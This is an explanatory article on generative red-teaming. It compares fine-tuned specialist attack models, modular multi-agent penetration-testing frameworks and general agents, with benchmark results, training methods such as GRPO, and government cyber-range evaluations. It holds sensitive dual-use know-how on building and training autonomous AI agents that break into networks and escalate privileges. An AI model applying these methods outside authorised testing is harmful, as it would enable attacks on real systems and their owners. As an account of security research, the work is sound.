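# Specialist Models, Modular Frameworks and General Agents in Generative Red-Teaming

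## What generative red-teaming is and what can be specialised

Generative red-teaming is authorised adversarial testing in which a generative AI model plans, writes or carries out the attacks. Like all security testing, it aims to find a system's weaknesses before an adversary does. The system under test, called the target, may be a web application, a company's whole network or another AI model. Researchers and companies have built dozens of automated attackers since 2023, and they disagree about what to specialise. Some train a model for red-teaming. Others build planners, memories and cooperating agents around an unmodified model, and others give a strong general model little more than a command line.

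### Red teams and penetration tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team in its security glossary as a group of people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault. A successful break-in proves that the bank has a weakness, but a failed one gives only some evidence of safety against the kind of attack the bank equipped the team to make. A team given lockpicks and rope can test the building, for example, but it would need something like the personnel files to test whether a confidence trickster could get in.

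Penetration testing is red-teaming applied to computer systems, and most of the direct evidence about generative attackers comes from it. In its 2008 guide to security testing, NIST describes assessors who mimic real attacks, usually looking for a combination of vulnerabilities that gives more access than any single one would. These testers prove that a flaw exists by exploiting it, whereas a vulnerability scanner only checks for signs of known flaws and produces many false positives.

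How many phases a test has is partly a matter of taste. NIST counts four and IEEE's *Penetration Testing* five, but they cover the same ground:

- Planning: the client and the testers agree the goals, the rules and the authorisation, and nobody touches the target yet.
- Reconnaissance: the testers gather information about the target, such as its public-facing services and the versions of its software.
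- Scanning, or enumeration: they turn that information into a map of possible ways in.
- Exploitation: they try those ways in, to see which of them really give access.
- Post-exploitation: they find out how far the access reaches, by gaining higher privileges on one machine or by moving from it to others.
- Reporting: they give the client a record of the findings, the evidence and the recommended repairs.

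NIST draws the middle phases as a loop, with attack leading back to discovery, because each foothold lets the testers see more of the network. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as a search that starts broad and then goes deep along promising paths, in which the tester must keep deciding when to abandon a path.

All this takes scarce experts a long time. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, report that one comprehensive test costs 2,500 to 50,000 dollars and that clients limit about 71% of projects to a single week. Automation is therefore appealing, but it covers only part of the list above. The recent systems that Deng and colleagues describe carry out reconnaissance, exploitation and post-exploitation, while somebody still has to set the scope and give permission.

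When the target is an AI model, an attack succeeds if it produces an output that the model's developer wanted to prevent, such as leaked private data. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test cases in which the attack succeeds. CSET's review of 23 red-teaming resources found that some tools use one generative model to attack another, and that more than half of the tools that run tests directly use a generative model to judge the target's answers. None of their documentation discussed how reliable those judgments were, which affects any success rate based on them.

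### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can only advise a human tester. Engineers turn it into an agent by putting it in a loop. A program sends the model the goal and a description of the available actions, and the model replies with an action. The program carries out the action and adds the result, such as a list of running services or an error message, to the model's input. The model then uses this result to choose its next action. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal, gives up or uses up its budget, which testers usually count in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

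Tools are the programs that the loop can run for the model, such as a scanner or a web browser. The most general is the shell, a text interface for running commands on a computer. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at once, and a long operation fills it with old output. Deng and colleagues found failed runs in which the agent no longer used login details from the reconnaissance phase when it needed them. Memory is meant to prevent this. The program keeps a store outside the window, which may be just a running list of findings, and puts the relevant parts back into the input. In retrieval, the program searches reference documents, such as tool manuals or notes on known vulnerabilities, during the task and adds the best matches to the model's input.

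A general agent is a general-purpose model in this simple loop, with ordinary tools. A framework is a more elaborate structure around a model, which does the reasoning and is called the backbone model. Peng and colleagues divide frameworks into agent architecture, planning, memory, execution and external knowledge. The architecture may have a single agent, or several that separately plan, scan and exploit. One backbone model can fill all of these roles if it is given different instructions for each.

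### Weights, structure and targets

"Specialised" can describe a generative red-teaming system's model weights, the structure around the model, or the range of targets. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output, and a specialist model is one whose weights a developer has trained further for red-team work. The structure around the model may suit penetration testing and little else. The range of targets may be as wide as any networked computer or as narrow as one class of flaw.

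A system's weights, structure and range of targets can be specialised independently. xOffense has specialised weights and a specialised structure. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on penetration-testing data and placed it inside a multi-agent framework. Its targets are broad, so *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a general-purpose system. Cochise is a multi-agent framework for one kind of target, networks that run Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Its built-in attack techniques are specialised, but its weights are not, and Deng and colleagues ran it with four off-the-shelf backbone models. PrivEx-LLM, also covered in the survey, has specialised weights and does a single job, gaining higher privileges on a machine that the attacker has already entered. It does this without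 a team of agents.

At the unspecialised end, Peng and colleagues gave minimal penetration-testing instructions to Claude Code and Kimi CLI, two commercial coding agents that were not built for this work.

If xOffense scores well, the fine-tuning or the framework could be responsible, and only an experiment that changes one while holding the other fixed can separate their effects. The term "general-purpose" is similarly ambiguous, since it can describe a model without special training or, as in the survey, a system without a restricted target.

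### Task accuracy and automation

Builders also mean different things by "better". Some mean task accuracy, which is how often a system gets one bounded step or question right. Others mean automation, which is how much of a whole operation the system completes without human help. Improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

Suppose two hypothetical systems each attempt a ten-step operation. System A gets each step right 90% of the time but cannot detect its own failures, so a single error ends the run. System B has an accuracy of only 70% per attempt, but it detects failures and can try each step up to three times. If steps and attempts are independent, which they seldom are in practice, A finishes the operation unaided with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. B completes any one step with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and all ten with probability 0.973¹⁰, or about 76%. B is clearly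 the better choice for an unattended overnight test, although A may well be more useful when an expert is there to catch its errors.

Real models show the same kind of gap. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of whole attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, reports that models commonly do well at single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put such tasks in sequence or recover from their own mistakes.

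### One try or several

A success rate also depends on how many tries the tester allows. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At *p* = 0.3, the success rate is 30% with one try and about 66% with three.

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. So one could truthfully report that the model solved the exercise, that it failed 70% of the time, or that it on average got about two-thirds of the way.

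The gap between the best result and the average can also be small. Deng and colleagues' own system, PentestGPT v2, reached a peak of 91% on a set of web challenges, against a mean of 89%. A single run is less reliable on longer exercises, and *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces a public set of simulated networks, reports unstable results across repeated runs. Which figure is more useful depends on the setting. If a red team can reset its target, the best result is informative because one success is enough to prove a weakness. The success rate for a single attempt is more relevant on a live network, where a failure may set off an alarm.

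### The test sets that recur

Many of the tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to recover a hidden string, so success is easy to check. The XBOW set has 104 challenges, all web applications, and Deng and colleagues say a typical solution takes one to three steps. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional competitions. Its measure of difficulty is how long the first human team took to solve each task, which He and colleagues note varies 747-fold across the set.

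A known weakness of published challenges is that their answers may be in a model's training data. He and colleagues cite a comparison of the same agent on a static benchmark and in live competitions, which identified 71 cases where the agent recalled a flag from training data. Excluding those cases lowered the mean success rate by 29%.

*AutoPenBench* (2024) has 33 tasks, 22 synthetic and 11 based on real published vulnerabilities, and gives partial credit for reaching milestones. *PentestGPT* (2023) came with a set of 13 practice machines. The goal is to take over each whole machine, but *PentestGPT* also divides the 13 targets into 182 sub-tasks, which allows finer scoring. A system can therefore complete a fair number of sub-tasks and still take over few machines.

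GOAD, short for Game of Active Directory, is a Windows network of five hosts in which an attacker must chain five to ten steps across several machines. Deng and colleagues consider it the current benchmark closest to a real corporate network, though it leaves out time pressure and the deception of employees.

AISI's tests of this kind are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack must pass through many linked steps. AISI estimates that "The Last Ones", the exercise with 32 steps, would take a human about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is an attack on an industrial control system, and Help Net Security counts seven steps in it (*AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Both exercises start after the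 attacker has gained a first foothold, and AISI acknowledges that they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

A harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to success. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result measures their capabilities, not how the public versions would respond to the same task. AISI's hardest range can no longer separate the two strongest models it has tried there.

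### From text-only advisers to reward-trained agents

He and colleagues, who reviewed 81 papers, divide the history of the field into four phases, each later one a response to a problem in the one before. In 2023 PentestGPT could keep an attack strategy coherent, but a person had to run every command and copy the output back. Over the next year developers gave single agents direct access to tools so that they could run commands themselves, but long operations filled the context until the agents' reasoning degraded. In 2024 and 2025 developers split the work among several agents so that each had less to keep track of, but the agents' methods still came from human examples. The systems of 2025 and 2026 rely less on human examples because they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model trains on its own attempts and an automatic check, such as whether it captured a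 flag, scores them. The phases are less distinct than these dates imply, since xOffense, from the multi-agent period, already included a fine-tuned model. Reward training is also difficult because successful attacks are rare at first, so a model needs a great many attempts to learn from, and the developers must reset the target after each one.

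## The case for a fine-tuned specialist model

Supporters of specialist models argue that developers can train a small model to follow expert practice, and that the result will be accurate, cheap and able to run on the tester's own computer. A model's size is its number of weights, so a "7B" model has about seven billion. A 4B model can run on a single consumer graphics card, while the strongest general models are much larger and run on their makers' servers.

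Pratama, Suryanto and colleagues (2024) point out in *CIPHER* that descriptions of how systems work are plentiful online, but that testers learn to choose among possible attacks through practice and seldom write down how they do it. A general model therefore has few examples of this skill to learn from, however large it is, which is why a specialist might be more accurate. Pratama and colleagues also expect a specialist to be easier to deploy, because a general model needs additional modules to do the work, and these are hard to troubleshoot and can introduce vulnerabilities.

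A penetration test turns up material that a client may not want to send to another company, such as passwords and proprietary code. In *Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason to want a small local model, along with the cost of the strongest hosted models and the difficulty of reproducing results that depend on them. They want a small model to come close to the best general models on one well-defined task at a small fraction of the price, but do not expect it to beat them.

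### Imitating experts

The simplest way to make a specialist is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples that pair a situation with an expert's response. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and training adjusts the weights so that the fragments the expert wrote become more probable. After enough examples, the model responds to a new situation roughly as the expert would. This training does not test whether the response works on a real machine.

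CIPHER, published in October 2024, is an early example. Its developers took a general 7B model from Mistral and trained it on hacking guides, tool documentation and more than 300 write-ups from a single blog, in which testers describe how they broke into practice machines. Another language model turned passages from the write-ups into conversations where a novice reports some findings and asks what to do next, and an expert answers with an explanation, the reasoning and an example. About two-thirds of the training text was general material, to keep CIPHER able to hold an ordinary conversation. CIPHER only gives advice, so a person has to run every command, as with the original PentestGPT.

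Pratama and colleagues built a test called FARR Flow to score this kind of advice without human graders. It is named after the findings, action, reasoning and result that make up each step of a write-up. The model under test receives the findings so far and has to name the most likely next action. A second language model compares the answer with the write-up and awards up to three points each for expecting the same outcome, aiming at the same service and targeting the same type of vulnerability. Whatever the model answered, the next question includes the true result of the write-up's step. FARR Flow therefore tests task accuracy, and a bad suggestion loses points on one question without changing the steps that follow.

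The test has 2,124 questions about 35 machines, all from write-ups that appeared after CIPHER's training data ended. CIPHER scored 52.59 out of 100, against 52.07 for Llama-3-70B, a general model. Llama-3-70B also judged the answers and may have favoured its own, as Pratama and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, half a point is too small a lead to show that either model gives better advice, and Llama-3-70B scored slightly higher on the machines of medium and hard difficulty. The result is better evidence for efficiency, since CIPHER, with 7B parameters, did about as well as a model ten times its size.

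The scores of the other small models provide weaker support for specialisation. A general 7B model from Mistral scored 49.29, so CIPHER's advantage over a closely related model was only about three points. Three other small security models scored lower than that general model. One of them, Lily, is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model and scored 36.23, which suggests that fine-tuning can harm a model's performance more than the new knowledge improves it.

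Pratama and colleagues found that CIPHER cannot troubleshoot the commands it provides, which is its main weakness. It sometimes invents options that a tool does not have, and does so more when the user keeps asking for the correct command. If a command fails, CIPHER may treat the target as unreachable or recommend a different tool instead of correcting the command. Pratama and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leads the model to treat every problem as a penetration-testing problem. This is a serious flaw in an assistant for beginners, who are least able to spot the mistake. An agent working alone would get stuck.

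### Imitating simulated sessions

To train an agent, developers need examples of whole sessions, with every command and its output. These are hard to collect because most capture-the-flag competitions give only temporary access to their machines. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated the machines instead. They gathered 6,188 write-ups from 543 competitions and had DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, act as both the player and the terminal. The player was given only the challenge and issued commands, while the terminal was also given the write-up and the flag and made up plausible output for each command. The terminal could also give a short hint when the player was stuck, because too few sessions reached the flag without hints.

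Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 9,464 sessions, all of which ended with the right flag. With one attempt per challenge, the 32B model's average success rate on three sets of challenges rose from 22.0% to 33.4%, a gain of 11.4 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper reported a gain of 13.1 points because it gave a lower starting score, 20.3%.

Most of the challenges the trained model solved were easy. Going by the percentages, it solved about 75 of the 91 high-school challenges, 26 of the 192 university ones and 7 of the 40 in Cybench, the professional set. Before training, it had solved about 60, 9 and 2. The relative improvement was larger on the two harder sets, but the specialist still failed more than four in five of their challenges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading general model of 2024, averaged 37.2% on the same tests and cost much more per solved challenge.

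The variety of the training material made a large difference. A 14B model scored 60.4% on the high-school set without this training, 58.2% after training on a tenth of the challenges, and 73.6% after training on all of them. Training on three sessions per write-up instead of one also raised its success rate on the university set from 5.7% to 9.9%.

Zhuo and colleagues also argue that the model has to be trained in security itself. They tested a 32B model that other researchers had fine-tuned to repair software, and it averaged 12.7%, against 23.2% for a general model of the same size and family. Its 7B counterpart solved nothing, mainly because it no longer followed instructions properly. These results support specialist training in security, but they also show how much general ability a model can lose through narrow training.

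Real sessions may be far more useful for training than simulated ones. In the same team's *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), models attacked running challenges and produced 486 successful sessions. Training on these brought the 32B model to 31.9%, almost as high as it had reached with 9,464 simulated sessions. The comparison is imperfect because a second model, Qwen3-Coder, helped produce the real sessions.

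### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a model learn from its own attempts instead of only imitating examples. He et al. say that models trained this way can discover attack strategies that no human demonstrated. Normann et al. report a more modest benefit. Their model committed to a promising approach sooner and carried it out more reliably, but the techniques it used were already public.

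A reward means little without a comparison, since almost any attempt succeeds at an easy task. A method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) therefore has the model attempt the same task several times, and compares each attempt with the average of its group. The result is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the actions in an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. According to He and colleagues, Pentest-R1 and Pen-Strategist, a model for planning attacks, were both trained this way.

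Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. A success therefore has three times as much influence on the weights as a failure. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a success has more influence when successes are rarer.

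If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and the mean is 0, so the top of the fraction is zero for every attempt. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the eight attempts. The same happens when all eight succeed.

This is why training stalls on long attacks. If a model gets each step right half the time and cannot recover from an error, it completes a three-step attack with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, and about 66% of its groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. On a ten-step attack, its chance falls to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and fewer than 1% of the groups contain a success. The developers would need about a thousand attempts, on average, to see one success.

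Long attacks also make it harder to tell which action was at fault. Pentest-R1's training gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. If the model takes nine good steps and one that makes the attempt fail, while another attempt in the group succeeds, training makes it less likely to repeat any of the ten.

Developers can either train the model on expert examples first, so that it succeeds often enough for most groups to contain both successes and failures, or add partial rewards for progress.

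### Pentest-R1

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied both remedies to an 8B reasoning model from DeepSeek. They first turned more than 500 public walkthroughs of practice machines into about 14,000 steps, each with a thought, a command and the observed result. The walkthroughs rarely recorded the thoughts, so another language model wrote a plausible one before each command, and people proofread its output. The 8B model then had to predict the next thought and command from the session so far. It earned a reward for the right format and a larger one for matching the expert's command. Although this stage used GRPO, it still amounted to imitation, because a different command that would have worked equally well earned little.

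In the live stage, the model attacked running challenges from the high-school set. It earned 1 point for capturing the flag and 0.1 for each valid command that ran successfully, and lost 0.1 for each command that failed. A group of failed attempts will usually have unequal scores, so the model can still learn from them. However, the scheme can score a slower attack higher. A run that captures the flag on its second turn earns 1.1, while a run that makes seven valid commands first earns 1.7. This does not seem to have done much harm, since the trained model used 31% fewer tokens on Cybench than the untrained one.

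Kong and colleagues tested the model with and without each stage of training to find out which stages mattered. They also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same walkthroughs. The table gives the share of tasks that each version solved in at least one of three attempts. The Cybench tasks were "unguided", meaning the model had to solve each one without a list of sub-tasks.

| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench, unguided (40 tasks) |
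|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| Walkthrough stage only | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| Live stage only | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Both stages | 24.2% | 15.0% |

On AutoPenBench, the untrained model solved one task, either stage alone raised that to three, and both together raised it to eight. This fits the idea that a model needs some competence before it can learn from rewards. But the percentages represent very few tasks, and on Cybench the results range only from three tasks to six. A few lucky runs could change these results, especially when the best of three attempts counts.

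The same caution applies to the comparison with general models. Pentest-R1 solved eight AutoPenBench tasks, one more than GPT-4o and one fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it tied with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Cybench. So an 8B model could keep up with some well-known general models of 2024 and 2025, though newer models have since overtaken all of them. Pentest-R1 used about 1.6 million tokens on Cybench, compared with roughly 0.6 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which offsets part of the saving from a smaller model.

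Supervised fine-tuning on the walkthroughs did not improve the success rate, and it lowered the share of AutoPenBench sub-tasks completed from 29.7% to 23.7%. Zhuo and colleagues, however, got large gains from the same method. The quality of the examples may explain the difference. Zhuo and colleagues trained on whole sessions, including some wrong turns, in the exact format the agent would later use. Kong and colleagues used tidier accounts, with thoughts that another model added afterwards.

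### PrivEsc-LLM

The strongest result for a specialist comes from a much narrower task, Linux privilege escalation, in which an ordinary user of a machine tries to gain administrator access. The task suits reward training because a program can check the outcome, an attack takes only a few steps, and a fresh copy of the machine is easy to start.

Normann and colleagues trained PrivEsc-LLM (listed as PrivEx-LLM in the survey by He and colleagues) from the 4B version of Qwen3. They wrote ten generators, each producing many variants of one kind of misconfiguration, such as a password left in a file. The user names, passwords and file locations differ between variants, so the model cannot simply memorise them.

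Training began with supervised fine-tuning on successful sessions from these machines. In the first version of the work, a much larger open-weight model produced the sessions. Normann and colleagues chose an open-weight model partly because the terms of closed models may forbid training other models on their output. The larger model succeeded so rarely that they had to show it the solutions. They then removed the solutions from the training data and rejected any session that revealed them. For the revised version, they used sessions from unguided attempts.

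Reinforcement learning followed, with eight attempts on each machine. The first version had an elaborate reward, with a bonus for speed, a small bonus for varied reconnaissance, and penalties for repeated or malformed commands. In the revised version, Normann and colleagues compared four rewards and chose one that depended on the attempt's outcome and duration. They also calculated the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation. With two successes in eight and a simple reward of 1 or 0, each success would then have an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Eight identical failures would still each have an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them, so it needs to succeed sometimes before this stage begins.

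Normann and colleagues tested each model on 12 scenarios from an existing benchmark, which they had held out of the training. They ran each model ten times on each scenario, or 120 runs per model, and counted how often it became administrator within 20 rounds, where a round is one call to the model. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, gave a success rate of 95.8%, which is the figure in He and colleagues' survey. The current abstract, from the revised version, gives 93.3%.

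| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 4B model | 42.5% | 40.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| After reinforcement learning (PrivEsc-LLM) | 95.8% | 93.3% |
| Strongest general rival | 97.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Inference cost per success, compared with that rival | over 100 times lower | about 83 times lower |
| One-time training cost | about $269 | about $121 |
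| Successes needed to recover the training cost | about 440 | about 700 |

In both versions, supervised fine-tuning brought the larger gain, about 38 points, and reinforcement learning added another 14 or 15. These results come from 120 runs per model, so they are much firmer evidence than Pentest-R1's ablation, which used only a handful of tasks.

PrivEsc-LLM is most useful when rounds are limited. Within five rounds it succeeded in 78.3% of runs, against 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. With more rounds, general models catch up. In the first version's tests, the general model DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in only 65.8% of runs within 20 rounds but in 94.2% within 60. It could eventually find most of the weaknesses, but it spent many rounds exploring first. Much of the specialist's advantage therefore comes from looking in the right places early, which is valuable if every round costs money and less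 so if the tester can let the agent run longer.

Training cost less in the revised version, but recovering that cost took more successes because each one saved less. The figures imply a saving of about 61 cents per success against Claude Opus 4.6 and about 17 cents against Claude Opus 4.7. A specialist is therefore a better investment for a team that escalates privileges all day than for one that does so a few times a month. The training cost also covers only computing, not the earlier work of designing the ten generators.

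PrivEsc-LLM's only failures in the revised version were in 8 of 10 runs on a scenario involving misused rights over software containers. This was the only family of weaknesses that Normann and colleagues had withheld entirely from training. In the first version, the model had succeeded in 9 of 10 runs on the same scenario, though it was allowed 60 rounds, and Normann and colleagues had taken this as a notable sign of transfer. One scenario is too little evidence to settle whether the skill transfers, but the revised result makes the earlier optimism hard to justify.

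Normann and colleagues propose to address this narrowness by training more specialists. Fine-tuning changed only a small add-on to the model, called an adapter. In the first version, the adapter had 0.44% as many weights as the model and took up 68 megabytes. A team could therefore keep one general model on its own computer and load a different adapter for each kind of work. Nobody has yet shown that this works across a whole penetration test, and they present it as a direction for research.

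Every machine in the test was vulnerable, whereas real testers spend much of their time on well-defended machines. The results therefore don't show whether PrivEsc-LLM would report weaknesses that don't exist, or whether it would stop at the right point when a machine is well defended.

### Scarce data, missing failures and costly resets

Developers of specialist models admit that they have little data to train on. Programmers publish problems and solutions, including code that still runs, whereas security competitions leave behind mostly prose. Zhuo and colleagues searched write-ups from 2017 to 2025 and had to discard many that contained little more than a link to another website. CIPHER's developers relied on one blogger's accounts, and they acknowledge that the model may have picked up that blogger's methods and a bias towards one training platform. They estimate that fully converting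 their existing sources into conversations would cost around $10,000, far more than the computing for PrivEsc-LLM.

Recorded failures are even scarcer. Write-ups usually leave out most of the dead ends, and so do sessions that a language model writes in one go. Zhuo and colleagues found such generated sessions too linear, with little human trial and error. They restored some of it by simulating a player and a terminal, but kept only the sessions that ended in success. The resulting training data includes some mistakes that the player corrected, but no cases where the right decision was to abandon the target.

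CIPHER cannot repair its own commands. In the first version of the PrivEsc-LLM work, four of the five failures within 60 rounds were similar: the model found the right weakness and chose the right technique, but a tool rejected its command. It then repeated faulty versions of that command up to 22 times and never recovered. Reinforcement learning should help, because the model encounters its own errors during training, but the training evidently did not remove the problem.

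Resetting the target after every attempt also adds to training time. The first version of PrivEsc-LLM trained for 1,000 steps of 80 attempts each, or about 80,000 attempts, each on a fresh machine. This took about 29 hours on four high-end graphics cards, even though each target was a single machine in a lightweight container, which starts quickly. A whole network such as GOAD takes much longer to restore. Attacks on it are also longer, so more attempts would fail and the model would learn nothing from more of the groups of attempts.

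## The case for a modular or multi-agent framework

Even after reward training, fine-tuned specialists can get stuck repeating a faulty command. Framework builders attribute such failures to poor organisation. In their view, a strong general model already has most of the security knowledge a penetration test needs, but it fails because it loses track of its findings, chooses its next step badly or misuses a tool. They think engineers can fix these faults by building structure around the model, without changing its weights.

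Experiments in *PentestGPT* gave this view early support. Before building the framework, its developers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard direct attacks on 13 practice machines, while certified testers carried out the instructions exactly as given. GPT-4 completed 95 of the 182 sub-tasks but took over only five machines. Across all three models, attempts failed most often because the model lost earlier results (74 cases), and next most often because it wrote commands incorrectly (55). The models also planned poorly. They tended to pursue their latest finding until they had exhausted it, and 235 times they suggested brute-forcing passwords when the standard solution did not call for it.

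### One finding through four components

Most frameworks have some form of planning, memory, tool interface and self-checking. To see what each is for, suppose an agent is halfway through examining a file server on a practice machine when a scan finds a web server on the same machine.

The first danger is that the model will stop working on the file server, because it gives most weight to the newest text in its input. A planner adds the web server to a list of open tasks, compares it with the unfinished file server task, picks whichever looks more promising and keeps the other on the list.

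The web server takes up one line in a long scan result, and fifty commands later the model may no longer use that line. The memory component therefore records the machine's address and the service's type and version, and supplies them again when a task concerns that machine.

The tool interface must turn an instruction such as "examine the web server" into a command a computer can run. In the loosest design, the model writes the command itself and may invent an option that the tool does not have. In the strictest, the model names only the task and the machine. Ordinary code then chooses the tool, fills in the settings and shortens the output before returning it to the model.

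Finally, if the examination finds nothing, the server may have no known weakness or the command may have failed. A model that mistakes a failed command for a clean result will abandon a good lead. A self-checking component compares the output with what the task should have produced and sends failed tasks back to the planner. If the examination reports a weakness, the component can exploit it to check that it is not a false positive.

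Developers can build each component as a separate agent, as a fresh conversation with the same model or as ordinary code. Many frameworks mix all three.

### PentestGPT's task tree

PentestGPT copies a human team in which a leader sets the strategy and junior testers carry out individual tasks without knowing the whole plan. It has three modules, each a separate conversation with the language model.

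The reasoning module acts as the team leader and maintains a task tree, a nested list that divides the test into services and then into single actions, each marked as finished, failed or still to do. After every result, the module updates the tree and checks that only the lowest-level entries have changed, since one action should not rewrite the overall plan. If anything else has changed, the model must redo the update. The module then lists the open tasks and recommends the one most likely to succeed.

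The generation module turns that task into detailed steps and then into commands. It starts a new conversation for each task so that earlier ones do not interfere. The parsing module condenses tool output, web pages and source code before passing them to the other two modules.

PentestGPT gives two reasons to doubt that a larger context window would stop a model from losing earlier results. Even GPT-4's 32,000 tokens would probably not hold a whole test, since a single tool can produce thousands of tokens. The model would also be likely to keep favouring recent text, however much it could take in.

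PentestGPT running on GPT-4 completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone and compromised eight machines rather than five. The gain was especially clear on machines of medium difficulty, where it completed 57 sub-tasks compared with 27. Neither system compromised a hard machine. The developers say this is because their design adds nothing to what the model knows about vulnerabilities, and hard machines often require testers to modify existing tools. The modular structure therefore helped most where the model already knew the individual steps.

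PentestGPT's developers also tested it with one module removed at a time. Removing the parsing module lowered performance only slightly. Without the reasoning module, PentestGPT completed only 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version. It did worse than GPT-4 with no framework, because the generation module's long, detailed instructions filled the conversation and obscured the original context. The reasoning module's task tree therefore contributed most to the framework's performance.

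PentestGPT also had some success outside its own benchmark, on ten machines then in use on the training site HackTheBox. It made five attempts on each machine and succeeded at least once on five of the machines, with 17 successes in the 50 attempts overall. The model fees came to $131.50. These tests do not show how much of the success depended on the person who ran the commands.

### VulnBot's task graph

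In *VulnBot*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), who later trained Pentest-R1, set out to remove the need for a human operator. They first ran two open-weight Llama models on AutoPenBench's 22 synthetic tasks and sorted 203 failures by cause. Lost context accounted for 42%, failed tools for 20% and wrong command settings for 19%. Both models had context windows of 128,000 tokens, four times as large as GPT-4's in the PentestGPT tests, so a larger window had not solved the problem of lost context.

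The causes of failure varied by phase. Failed tools and wrong settings together made up 65% of failures in scanning, while lost context made up 65% in reconnaissance. The reconnaissance figure is odd because an agent has little context to lose at the start of a test, but Kong and colleagues explain that the models often misunderstood the user's initial description in this phase. More than half of all "lost context" failures came from reconnaissance, so better memory would probably fix fewer of them than the overall figure suggests.

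VulnBot divides a test into reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation, with a separate role for each. Within each role, the planner builds a graph that links each task to the tasks that depend on it. Unlike in PentestGPT's tree, where every task has a single parent, a task in this graph can depend on several others. For example, an attempt to log in may require first finding both a service and a password.

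After each task, one session judges whether it succeeded and another revises the plan. A merging routine keeps the completed tasks, so a new plan cannot erase them. At the end of each phase, a summariser passes the findings to the next role, including any access the agent has already gained. If a command produces more than 8,000 characters of output, the model extracts the key points first.

Kong and colleagues then ran all 33 AutoPenBench tasks five times. With Llama 3.1 405B as its backbone, VulnBot completed 10 of the 33 tasks (30.3%), while the same model alone completed 3. Counting each run separately, VulnBot succeeded in 19 of 165 runs and the model alone in 7. The framework also made the model more consistent. Sub-tasks completed at least once in five runs rose by 41%, from 103 to 145 out of 210, while total completions across all five runs doubled, from 260 to 524 out of 1,050.

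Most of VulnBot's runs failed later in the test, with 9 ending in reconnaissance, 32 in scanning and 105 in exploitation. The structure brought the model to exploitation, the difficult part, more often, but the model usually got stuck there.

The same experiments included an automated version of PentestGPT, in which VulnBot's code extracted the commands, ran them and returned the output. With Llama 3.1 405B, this version also completed 3 of the 33 tasks, and it completed fewer sub-tasks than the model alone (84 compared with 103). PentestGPT's gain did not carry over to unattended use with a different model, perhaps because the people in the original tests had contributed more than their instructions allowed, or because prompts written for GPT-4 did not suit Llama.

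### RedTeamLLM and the choice between general and specialised tools

An interface built around particular tools prevents many mistakes, but it also rules out anything its developers did not foresee. In *RedTeamLLM*, Challita and Parrend (2025) list this tension between generality and specialisation among five requirements for an attacking agent, and they favour generality. Their agent has full control of a terminal, so it can install another version of a tool or write its own script. The design also stores past operations as trees of tasks so the planner can avoid approaches that have already failed.

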